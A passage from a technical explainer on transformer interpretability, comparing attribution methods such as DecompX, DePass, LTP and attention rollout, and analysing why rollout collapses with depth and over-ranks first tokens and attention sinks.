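|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without feed-forward network | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

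DecompX is clearly the best on all four datasets, but the last row suggests that much of its lead comes from including the classifier rather than from handling cancellation. Without the classifier, DecompX ranks tokens by the length of their parts in the final vector. This version does worse than GlobEnc on SST-2, and on the other three datasets it beats GlobEnc with the feed-forward network by only 0.03 to 0.06. Adding the classifier improves results by 0.07 to 0.34.

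This makes sense because the test measures the probability of the predicted class, so a method does better if it can separate the tokens that support that class from those that oppose it. Carrying vectors still accounts for some of the gain, because a product of norms leaves no vector to pass to the classifier.

### What the feed-forward network changes

The feed-forward network doesn't move information between positions, but it can change the proportions of what a position already contains. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured how much this affects norm-based maps. They split the activation function's output with integrated gradients, starting from zero:

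$$\zeta_k \int_0^1 \phi'(\lambda \zeta)\, d\lambda = \frac{\phi(\zeta)}{\zeta}\, \zeta_k$$

This holds because $\phi(0) = 0$. The result is the same rule that DecompX uses, so two different arguments lead to the same split.

One study compared attention maps before and after the feed-forward network, measuring the change as 1 minus the Spearman correlation between them. Averaged over layers, the change was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. In BERT, it was largest in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. The network often amplified links between tokens that form a unit, such as "soap" and "opera". The effect correlated only weakly with how often two tokens occur together (0.06 to 0.14).

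The next two steps undo much of the change. In most layers, the vector carried by the residual connection is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output, so adding it moves the map back toward its earlier state. Normalization then shrinks the entries where the feed-forward output is largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of entries with the smallest factors in $\gamma$ (about 8 of BERT-base's 768), the average change fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. The feed-forward network's effect on the maps therefore depends on very few entries, the same kind of outliers that caused problems for GlobEnc.

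This helps explain why GlobEnc lost little in the removal test when the feed-forward network was left out. DecompX loses much more on three of the four datasets (0.13 on SST-2), possibly because it scores tokens by how far they push toward a class, and the feed-forward network can turn the vector a token contributes toward or away from that class without changing its length much. The effect doesn't appear on QNLI, so it depends on the task.

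### Successors for large language models

Carrying vectors takes a lot of memory because every position needs one vector for each input token. For a text of 1,000 tokens in a model with $d = 4096$, that is about 4 billion numbers at each layer, or 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Rollout needs only a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, which holds 1 million numbers.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, nevertheless applied the idea to generative models, including Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. Like DecompX, DePass keeps the attention weights and activations fixed, and the tokens' scores add up to the logit, the model's score for a possible next token before the softmax. The main difference is in the feed-forward network, where DePass divides each neuron's output with a softmax over the tokens' inputs to that neuron:

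$$\frac{e^{\zeta_k}}{\sum_{m} e^{\zeta_m}}\, \phi(\zeta)$$

If two tokens add 10 and −9.9 to a neuron that outputs 0.1, DecompX's rule gives them 10 and −9.9, which are huge compared with the output. DePass gives nearly all of the 0.1 to the first token. But DePass's formula also gives a share to tokens that add nothing, because $e^0 = 1$. If one token adds 3 and 999 others add 0, the first gets only 2% of the neuron's output.

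Researchers can also project the vectors onto directions other than a logit. Hong and colleagues gave models prompts that contained false information and traced a direction associated with untruthful answers back to the input tokens. Masking the tokens that contributed most raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on one set of facts from 10% to 43%. An earlier method that used each position's own hidden vector reached 26%, but it did better than the newer method on a second dataset with two Qwen2 models.

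Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, avoid the memory cost by working backward. Once the attention weights, activations and normalization factors are fixed, the path from an embedding $x$ to the final vector is linear and can be written as a matrix $M$. If $t$ is the vector that the model uses to score the predicted word, then

$$(xM) \cdot t = x \cdot (t M^{\top}).$$

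LTP sends $t$ back through the model once and takes its dot product with each embedding, instead of sending every token forward. Each position then needs only one vector, however long the text is. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, LTP took 129 seconds, compared with 5,452 for DePass.

LTP also traces each token's influence on the attention weights, through the queries and keys, and on the gates in Llama's feed-forward network. DecompX and DePass hold both fixed. A token's LTP score can therefore include its role in directing attention to another token. This requires a further approximation, and the scores no longer add up exactly to the logit.

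Jantsch and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B by replacing token embeddings with zeros. Each method's score is the probability of the correct answer when only its top-ranked tokens are kept, minus the probability when only those tokens are zeroed, summed over different numbers of tokens. They used simple factual statements (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and long film reviews (IMDb).

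| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP ranks first on all three, and DePass ranks below the simple average of attention weights on all three. On the film reviews, DePass does worse than a random ranking. Hong and colleagues had found the opposite on Llama-2-13B, where removing DePass's top tokens hurt the prediction more than removing those chosen by attention. The models and the ways of removing tokens differ, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that scores can add up exactly to the logit and still rank tokens badly. The softmax rule might be part of the reason in long texts, although neither paper tests this.

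Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the best method also depends on the model. They compared ALTI-Logit with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). ALTI-Logit is a version of ALTI that splits the logit, but it still multiplies ALTI's matrices and doesn't trace feed-forward outputs back to the tokens. LRP sends the logit backward and divides it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed. It holds the attention weights fixed, while its variant AttnLRP also assigns them part of the score. The models had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and the table shows how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens.

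| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient length | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Random ranking | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP is best on Llama, and larger versions of both models show the same pattern. On BERT-base, the plain gradient does as well as AttnLRP. The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb uses the subject to do so, which is reasonable but not certain. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods changes between model families with such similar components.

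## Why does rollout make tokens look alike in deep models?

On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, attention rollout ranked tokens far worse than a plain average of the attention weights. Depth may be part of the reason. Rollout multiplies one averaging matrix per layer, and the rows of such a product tend to become more alike as the number of layers grows. Row $i$ holds the scores for output position $i$, so a deep enough rollout can give every output position nearly the same scores and therefore the same ranking. (Under a causal mask, these shared scores pile up on the first token.)

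### Averages of averages

If a model used the first layer of the earlier three-token example in every layer, its rollout would be a power of that layer's matrix, which has already been averaged with the identity. Each cell shows the scores of input tokens a, b and c.

| Output position | 1 layer | 4 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.800, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.588, 0.174, 0.238 | 0.519, 0.182, 0.299 |
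| b | 0.400, 0.550, 0.050 | 0.587, 0.215, 0.198 | 0.522, 0.182, 0.297 |
| c | 0.100, 0.100, 0.800 | 0.348, 0.174, 0.478 | 0.505, 0.182, 0.313 |

After one layer, rollout ranks each position's own token first. After 12 layers, it ranks a first, c second and b third for all three positions, and the scores for any token differ by less than 0.02 between positions. Each added layer replaces every row with a weighted average of the old rows, so the rows can't spread further apart.

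The identity matrix in rollout doesn't prevent the rows from becoming alike. In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) multiply a single attention matrix by itself until its rows agree. They show that averaging the matrix with the identity first leads to the same final row, only more slowly. They use this row to measure each token's overall importance within one attention head. Equal rows can therefore still carry information about the tokens, but not about any particular output position.

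### How fast the rows converge

Biccari and colleagues measure the convergence with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between two rows:

$$\kappa(A) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,j} \sum_{k} |A_{ik} - A_{jk}|$$

It is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when two rows have no token in common. In the example's first layer, the raw attention rows of b and c differ most. They are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so

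$$\kappa(A) = \tfrac12 (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.6.$$

If each token holds a number, the gap between the largest and smallest number after averaging with $A$ is at most the coefficient $\kappa(A)$ times the gap before. The coefficient of a product of matrices is therefore at most the product of their coefficients.

The identity matrix has a coefficient of 1, because its rows have nothing in common. Averaging it with $A$ therefore gives the bound

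$$\kappa(0.5\,I + 0.5\,A) \le 0.5\,(1 + \kappa(A)).$$

If $\kappa(A) = 0.6$ in each of 24 layers, every factor of the rollout has a coefficient of at most 0.8, so the whole rollout has a coefficient of at most $0.8^{24}$, or about 0.005. This bound depends heavily on the assumed residual weight. With an attention share of 0.2, close to what norm measurements suggest for BERT-base, the bound would be $0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.6 = 0.92$ for each factor and about 0.14 for all 24 layers.

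The bound proves that the rows of a rollout converge with depth if, for example, $\kappa(A)$ stays below some fixed value under 1 in every layer, because the product then approaches 0. Softmax weights are always positive, so $\kappa(A)$ is below 1 in each layer, but it could approach 1 in later layers, and the product might then not approach 0.

When a rollout's coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row, differing by a total of less than $2\kappa(R)$ in absolute value. The average row is the column sums of $R$ divided by the number of tokens, which is why Biccari and colleagues rank inputs by column sums. But the coefficient doesn't determine what this shared row looks like. It is 0 both when every position spreads its score evenly over all tokens and when every position gives its whole score to the same token.

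In their models for predicting age from metabolic measurements, the coefficient of the rollout averaged over the test data fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20. The models predicted about equally well at every depth. Completely even attention would give a coefficient of exactly $0.5^L$ for $L$ layers, which is 0.125 for 3 layers and 0.00000095 for 20. The measured values are not far above these, so the steep fall is weak evidence of what the models learned. Training did change the shared row, whose total absolute difference from an even distribution was 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models and about 0.02 in untrained ones. But that doesn't make the row a good explanation, and the complete rollout rankings hardly correlated with approximate Shapley values.

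### When the layer bound is exact

Rola found that the bound for one layer is an equality if and only if, for at least one of the pairs of tokens whose rows differ most, each token attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it. The example fails this condition because its most different rows belong to b and c, and c gives b a weight of 0.2 while b gives itself only 0.1. Adding the identity raises b's weight on itself, but the first 0.1 of that increase only closes this gap, and the rest pushes the rows apart. The averaged matrix therefore has a coefficient of 0.75, below the bound of 0.8.

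The bound can also fail completely. Suppose two tokens attend only to each other:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0.5\,I + 0.5\,A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\kappa(A) = 1$, so the bound is 1, but the averaged matrix has equal rows and a coefficient of 0.

Random matrices meet Rola's condition in only 24–30% of cases. Rola tested how often trained models meet it by checking every layer on 512 images or text sequences for each pretrained model, and on 4,000 table rows for FT-Transformer, a model for tabular data. One version of the test uses only content tokens (image patches, words or table columns), and the other also includes special tokens. In most DINOv2 models, the special tokens include registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image.

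| Model | Condition holds, content tokens | Condition holds, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 100% | 91.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 99.9% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 99.98% | 81.9% |
| DINOv2-B without registers | 99.95% | 97.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.7% | 89.7% |
| DistilBERT | 100% | 96.8% |
| DeiT-B (image classifier) | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (image classifier) | 64.4% | 64.1% |
| FT-Transformer, three setups | 11–44% | 10–32% |

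In DINOv2, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, special tokens cause nearly all the failures. Leaving them out removes 713 of the 732 failures in the two language models. This fits the condition, which fails when a token in the most different pair gets more attention from its partner than from itself, as an attention sink easily can. In about half of DINOv2's layers, a single register or the classification token also strongly affects the coefficient of the attention averaged over images. Ignoring all pairs that include this token lowers the coefficient by up to 0.16, compared with at most a few thousandths when the deciding token is an ordinary patch.

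In the two image classifiers, the failures come from the patches themselves and occur only in later layers. Rola doesn't explain why. Most of the failures are small. The bound typically overstates the part of the coefficient that depends on attention by 1.6% in DeiT-B and 3.7% in ViT-B/16. A failure can't be larger than the attention weights involved, and these are small when attention is spread over about 200 patches. With only 8 table columns, the typical overstatement was 23–38%.

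### A collapsed rollout in a working model

Even when the bound is exact in almost every layer, multiplying the layers' bounds together gives a poor estimate for the whole rollout. Rola compared this estimate with the actual rollout for DINOv2.

| Model | Layers | Bound, mean over images | Coefficient of the average rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 12 | 0.44 | 0.093 |
| DINOv2-B | 12 | 0.36 | 0.075 |
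| DINOv2-L | 24 | 0.065 | 0.0022 |

The bound is about 5 to 30 times too high. Part of the gap exists because the coefficient of a product of matrices is usually smaller than the product of their coefficients. In the three-token example, twelve layers with a coefficient of 0.75 each give a bound of 0.032, but the actual value is 0.017. The rest comes from averaging the rollouts over images, which hides differences between rows that vary from image to image.

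The rows must therefore be nearly equal when the bound is small, but they can also be equal when it is large. For the two tokens that attend only to each other, the rows are equal after the first layer, yet the bound stays at 1 however many layers there are.

For DINOv2-L, the coefficient of 0.0022 describes an average over images, so a single image's rollout may have a higher one. The bound applies to single images, and its mean of 0.065 implies that, on average, any two patches share at least 93.5% of their scores. If the model mixed tokens only in the way rollout assumes, all patches would end up with almost the same vector. But DINOv2's patch vectors differ enough to label the object at each pixel and estimate its distance from the camera.

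Something that rollout omits must keep the tokens distinct. The candidates are the value and output matrices, the feed-forward network, normalization, and the learned factors that DINOv2 applies to each block's output in place of rollout's fixed residual weight. For example, suppose two tokens hold the numbers 5 and 3, and each attends equally to both. The attention average is 4, so rollout's formula gives 4.5 and 3.5, which halves the difference. But if the value and output matrices together multiply by −1, the real layer adds −4 to each token, which gives 1 and −1. The difference is still 2, and the 4 that the tokens had in common is gone. A feed-forward network can also enlarge a difference that attention has reduced. Rola's measurements don't show which of these candidates matters most in DINOv2.

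How much this collapse harms a ranking depends on the task. Explaining a classifier with a single output position requires only one row of the rollout, and that row can still rank the right tokens first. But if a model labels every patch or word separately, a collapsed rollout can't explain why two positions got different labels.

### Rank collapse concerns the vectors

Researchers also use the term rank collapse for a related problem in which the token vectors themselves become equal. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that this happens in networks made only of attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward networks. Let $\mathrm{res}(X)$ be what remains of the stacked vectors $X$ after subtracting the single vector that best fits all positions. For one head per layer, and with $\beta$ as a limit on the size of the weight matrices,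 they showed that

$$\|\mathrm{res}(X^L)\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)^{\frac{3^L - 1}{2}} \|\mathrm{res}(X^0)\|^{3^L}.$$

Each layer roughly cubes the remaining differences. If the factor in brackets is 1 and the differences start at 0.5, they are at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. A fixed coefficient of 0.5 per layer would still leave 0.06 after three. Collapse is this fast because similar tokens produce similar queries and therefore similar attention rows, which make the tokens even more similar. Rollout lacks this feedback because it takes its attention matrices from the complete model, where the tokens stay distinct, so its rows converge at the slower rate of ordinary matrix products.

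When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the vectors in all three quickly collapsed, which did not happen in the complete models. *Force without transmission* (2026) produced collapse in networks of about 10 million parameters by weakening the residual connection. Restoring the connection brought back the rank, but the loss didn't return to a healthy level.

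Theorists still disagree about whether normalization helps prevent collapse. Dong and colleagues argued that it plays no role. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) gives counterexamples in which normalization and suitable value matrices keep the vectors distinct. It also proves that attention alone still causes collapse under causal and many sparse masks, though more slowly when each token attends only to its neighbors. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) argues that normalization doesn't prevent collapse and that residual connections generally do, though not under all conditions.

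Rollout also models the residual connection, as half of every factor, and still collapses. Another experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests that rollout gives too much weight to long chains of attention. They trained small transformers to memorize labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, then tested paths separately by how many attention steps they contained. Paths with one step reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. In a six-layer model, standard rollout gives 9% of its weight to paths with one attention step and 89% to longer ones. The models tested were tiny, and a path that is useless alone may still help when combined with others, but the result is consistent with the low mixing ratios in BERT.

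### Connections that sparse attention removed

Some models save computation by letting each token attend to only a few others and setting the remaining weights to zero. A rollout over several layers can replace these zeros with positive scores. For example, suppose token 3 can attend only to itself and token 2, token 2 can attend only to itself and token 1, and each splits its attention equally. Token 3 never attends to token 1, but a two-layer rollout gives token 1 a score of $0.25 \cdot 0.25 = 0.0625$ for position 3, through token 2.

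Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, measured this in a model that estimates a person's pulse from a video of their face. Each of its six attention layers keeps only the 40 highest-scoring regions for each query. In the first layer, this sets about half of the weights between different positions to zero. After all six layers, rollout gave a positive score to every connection that at least one layer had removed. These connections held about 48% of the total score between different positions. Their median score was 0.0106, compared with 0.0192 for connections that no layer removed.

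A positive score isn't necessarily a mistake, although Chen and Nordling call it leakage. In the small example, token 3 can receive information about token 1 through token 2, and rollout is meant to count such indirect routes. Wu and colleagues' proof for sparse masks relies on the same fact, that tokens can influence each other over several layers without attending to each other directly. Rollout may still give these routes too much weight.

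The evidence is mixed. The pulse signal comes from skin, so Chen and Nordling measured how much of each heat map fell on the face and neck. Restricting each query to 40 regions raised the median share from 0.35 to 0.59 for plain attention but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.57 for rollout. But rollout and plain attention had the same median faithfulness score, 0.85, in a test of whether masking higher-scoring regions changes the predicted signal more. The extra regions in rollout's map may therefore look wrong to a person without making the map less faithful to the model.

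The value and output matrices lengthen or shorten each token's vector by some factor. Multiplying each token's column by that factor raised the share of the score on skin from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share increased in all 141 video clips. This suggests that some of the leaked score came from tokens with little to pass on, which is the error norm-based analysis aims to correct. All the clips come from 12 people filmed sitting still, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

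### Scores that vanish

Standard rollout's scores for an output position always sum to 1. Some other methods that multiply maps across layers lack this constraint, so their scores can shrink to almost nothing. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) call this "vanishing attributions" in *SkipPLUS*. They found it in image classifiers when they applied methods developed for text.

Whether rollout makes tokens look alike depends on both the method and the model. ALTI sets some contributions to zero, and on the classifier ViT Base the product of its maps was zero almost everywhere. Its ranking there was worse than a random one, although it was competitive on a larger model, EVA Large. GlobEnc's scores vanished on EVA Large but not on ViT Base.

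The remedy is to add maps instead of multiplying them. Let $f_l$ be the part of the model from layer $l$ to the output, $x_l$ the vectors that enter it, and $S$ any method that scores those vectors. With layers numbered from 0 to $L - 1$, the two versions are

$$\text{PLUS} = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} S(f_l, x_l), \qquad \text{SkipPLUS} = \sum_{l=\lceil L/2 \rceil}^{L-1} S(f_l, x_l).$$

PLUS applies the method once from every starting layer and adds the results, so a map of near-zeros from one starting layer can't cancel the others. Mehri and colleagues introduced SkipPLUS, which leaves out the first half of the layers, because the early layers gave noisy maps. The maps were noisy even with DecompX, which doesn't multiply maps, so vanishing scores can't be the only problem with long chains.

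They tested the methods on three image classifiers by removing the highest-scoring patches and by adding patches in order of their scores. They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects. DecompX with SkipPLUS was the best on nearly every measure and clearly better than DecompX alone.

Skipping layers makes scores harder to interpret, because a score from the middle layer applies to a vector that already mixes in information from other patches, not to the original patch. For images this may do little harm, because a slightly blurred map can still mark the right object. In text, the score could end up on the wrong word. Mehri and colleagues left text models to future work.

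## Why do first tokens, separators and other uninformative tokens rank so high?

In models that generate text, rollout often ranks the first token far above the words a prediction depends on, for two separate reasons. First, under a causal mask, the first token is the only one that every position can draw on, so it collects score even when no layer gives it extra weight. The second reason is attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much attention from many positions although they carry little relevant content. Sinks also occur without a causal mask. For example, BERT's separators receive large attention weights, but these weights multiply short vectors.

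### More paths lead to early tokens

Suppose a model reads three tokens under a causal mask and every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. After averaging with the identity matrix, each layer has the matrix

$$\tilde{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.167 & 0.167 & 0.667 \end{pmatrix}$$

In a single layer, no position that can attend to both token 1 and token 2 gives more weight to token 1. But after two layers, position 3 gives 0.319 to token 1, 0.236 to token 2 and 0.444 to itself. Position 3 can reach token 1 by three paths (through position 1, 2 or 3), token 2 by two and itself by one. In the random walk, each step can go back or stay but never go forward, so a walk that reaches token 1 stays there.

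| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| 6 | 0.732 | 0.180 | 0.088 |
| 12 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

A larger residual weight only slows this down. With an attention share of 0.2 instead of 0.5, token 1 still gets 0.61 after 12 layers.

In a model with $L$ layers, the number of paths to a token $x$ positions back is $\binom{L-1+x}{x}$. With 12 layers and a 128-token text, the last position has about $6 \times 10^{15}$ paths to the first token and only one to its own token. To correct for this bias toward early tokens, Abnar and Zuidema advised normalizing by the attention's receptive field (the positions it can reach) before applying rollout or flow to a decoder, but they didn't give a formula.

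### Does all the score end up on the first token?

In a model made only of causal attention layers, the first token ranks highest for any text if there are enough layers. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the plain product of the attention matrices, which is rollout without the identity matrix. The proof assumes limits on the weight matrices that keep every permitted attention weight above some $\varepsilon > 0$. The product can be read as a random walk that starts at an output token and follows the attention weights back through the layers. From position $j$, the walk moves to an earlier position with probability at least $(j-1)\varepsilon$ in each layer, and causal masking stops it from moving to a later one. The score of every token after the first therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, and the content of the text affects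 only how quickly this happens.

The mask affects where the score converges and how fast. If each position can see only the last few tokens, the score still converges to the first token of the whole text, but more slowly. If the first $K$ tokens can all see each other and every later token can see them, the score converges to those $K$ tokens as a group.

Positional encodings, which give the model information about word order, can work against the mask. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty of $m$ from the attention score for each token of distance, before the softmax. Wu and colleagues showed that, up to constant factors, a token $x$ positions back then scores

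$$\binom{L-1+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}.$$

The number of paths grows with distance while the penalty factor shrinks, and their product is largest near $x = (L-1)/(e^m - 1)$ tokens back, where $L$ is the number of layers and $m$ is the penalty. With 12 layers, the peak is about 105 tokens back for a penalty of 0.1 and 17 for a penalty of 0.5. With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.1, it is about 219 tokens back. If the text is shorter than the distance to the peak, the first token scores highest.

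Some of the score that rollout gives to early tokens may reflect real influence rather than an artifact of multiplying matrices. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to look up an item's label among eight item–label pairs, with the right answer equally likely at every position. When the same item appeared twice with different labels, deeper networks favored the earlier label more strongly, whichever positional encoding they used.

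Their theorem leaves out the residual connection. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put it back in, with an attention share $\lambda_t$ that can differ between layers:

$$R^{(t)} = (1 - \lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

Under similar assumptions, the result depends on the sum of attention's shares over infinitely many layers. If the sum is infinite, all the score ends up on the first token, but if it is finite, as with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every position keeps part of its own score. A constant share always has an infinite sum, so standard rollout puts all the score on the first token in the limit, even though it includes a residual connection. Rollout with a constant share of 0.2 would do the same.

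Real models have a finite number of layers, so a rollout's ranking depends on how close it has come to collapse. Herasimchyk and colleagues identify three factors that shift the scores at finite depth. The causal mask shifts them toward the start of the text, while a stronger residual connection and a positional encoding that favors nearby tokens shift them toward the end. In the models they studied, these factors often produce a U-shaped profile, with scores high at both ends and lower in the middle.

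### Comparing the profiles with measured influence

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested this on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used the length of the gradient to measure how sensitive the predicted next token's probability was to each input embedding, then averaged these lengths by position over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. They compared the resulting profile with three versions of rollout that differ only in the attention share. The distance in the table is how far the score would have to move along the text, on average, to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

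| Model | Measured shares | Standard rollout (share 0.5) | Attention only (share 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| MPT-7B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for standard rollout and 0.09 with measured shares. So the fixed residual weight of 0.5 barely improves on leaving out the residual connection. Blank-out scores also supported the comparison. When Herasimchyk and colleagues strengthened or weakened the attention output inside six of the models, their version predicted which way influence would shift in all 24 comparisons.

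The first three models in the table use ALiBi. For these models, the matrices used contained only the causal mask and the distance penalties, with no information about the words, so they couldn't contain sinks. Standard rollout still missed the measured profile by about 60% of the text's length, so the mask and the wrong residual weight are enough to make rollout very inaccurate.

The measured share for a layer comes from the lengths of its vectors. With $X^{(t-1)}$ for all the vectors entering the layer, $Y^{(t)}$ for the attention output and $X^{(t)}$ for their sum, it is

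$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|Y^{(t)}\| + \big(\|X^{(t)}\| - \|X^{(t-1)}\|\big)}{2\,\|X^{(t)}\|}.$$

This measure averages the length of the attention output alone and the length that output adds to the sum. Each length is calculated over all tokens together, which could be a problem in models where the first token's vector is far longer than the others. If the first vector has length 10,000 and the other 255 have length 50, the first makes up 99% of the sum of squares, so the measured share mostly describes that token. The good fit might partly depend on this.

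These profiles are also averages over many texts. They show how much of a ranking can come from position alone, but not whether rollout with measured shares would rank the right words highest in a particular sentence.

### How attention sinks form

The second cause is that individual layers can give the first token a large share of their attention. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard language model gave the first token 46.7% of its attention, averaged over layers, and 83% in one layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that such attention sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens, so the token's meaning has little to do with them.

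Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear transformation to it in every text. This turns its vector toward a direction that one or two early feed-forward blocks strongly amplify, producing values in the thousands in a few entries of the vector. These values are called massive activations. In the seven models they tested, over 98% of the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere. Periods and line breaks can trigger them later in the text because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

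The residual connection carries the large values through the middle of the network, where they dominate the normalization before each attention block until late blocks cancel them. For example, normalizing (1000, 1, 2, −1) to an average squared entry of 1 gives about (2, 0.002, 0.004, −0.002), and (1000, −3, 0, 5) gives about (2, −0.006, 0, 0.01). The attention block therefore receives almost the same vector for both tokens. Their keys are nearly constant from text to text, so a head can learn queries that match them whatever the other words are.

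In Llama-2-7B, the amplifying block is in the second layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* likewise found that the first token's attention and vector length both jump around layer 2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes massive activations as emerging abruptly in one layer rather than gradually.

But sinks can form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing one feature at a time. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are, and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text.

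| Version | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Gate for each head that depends on the current vector | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Gate for each entry that depends on the current vector | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Trained only on predictions from position 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

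Extra normalization removes most of the massive activations but leaves the attention sinks. Training only on predictions with a long context reduces the sinks, while the activations grow tenfold.

### What sinks do for the model

The gates in the table multiply a head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1. When these factors depend on the current vector, the model can reduce a head's output where it isn't useful, and the sinks nearly disappear. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks normally serve the same purpose. A head with nothing to contribute can put most of its weight on a token that adds little, as BERT's heads seem to do with the separator. A sink's large attention weight therefore mostly indicates how much the head's output is reduced. Sun and colleagues also found that heads with sinks give most of their remaining attention to nearby tokens, which fits the drop in sinks when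 the model never trains on short contexts.

Wu and colleagues link sinks to the attention mask, because earlier experiments found them on exactly the tokens that every position can reach, directly or indirectly. The mask helps determine which token becomes the sink, but it can't be the whole explanation. BERT has sinks without a causal mask, and the gated models lose most of their sinks despite having one.

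In image models, uninformative parts of the picture can also draw high attention. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Darcet and colleagues that some redundant tokens in vision transformers act as "registers" that store attention. A heat map may then highlight an unimportant patch. Models with dedicated register tokens, such as most of the DINOv2 models in Rola's tests, can store this attention there instead, and users can leave those tokens out of the map without losing any part of the image.

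Sinks do more damage to rollout in a decoder than in an encoder. In an encoder, a sink usually attends to other tokens in the layer below, so part of the score it collects moves on. Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself and keeps everything. If every later position gives the first token a weight $w$ in each of $L$ layers, and the attention share is $s$, the first token's score for any later position is exactly

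$$1 - (1 - s w)^L.$$

For 28 layers, this gives the following scores, using the average weights that Qiu and colleagues measured with and without a gate.

| Weight on the first token | Attention share 0.5 | Attention share 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.7% (standard model) | 99.9% | 94% |
| 4.8% (gated model) | 49% | 24% |

These are only rough estimates because weights vary between layers in real models, but they suggest that a better residual weight can't fix rollout when sinks are strong, and that the first token can get a large score even when sinks are weak.

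### Rollout on decoder models

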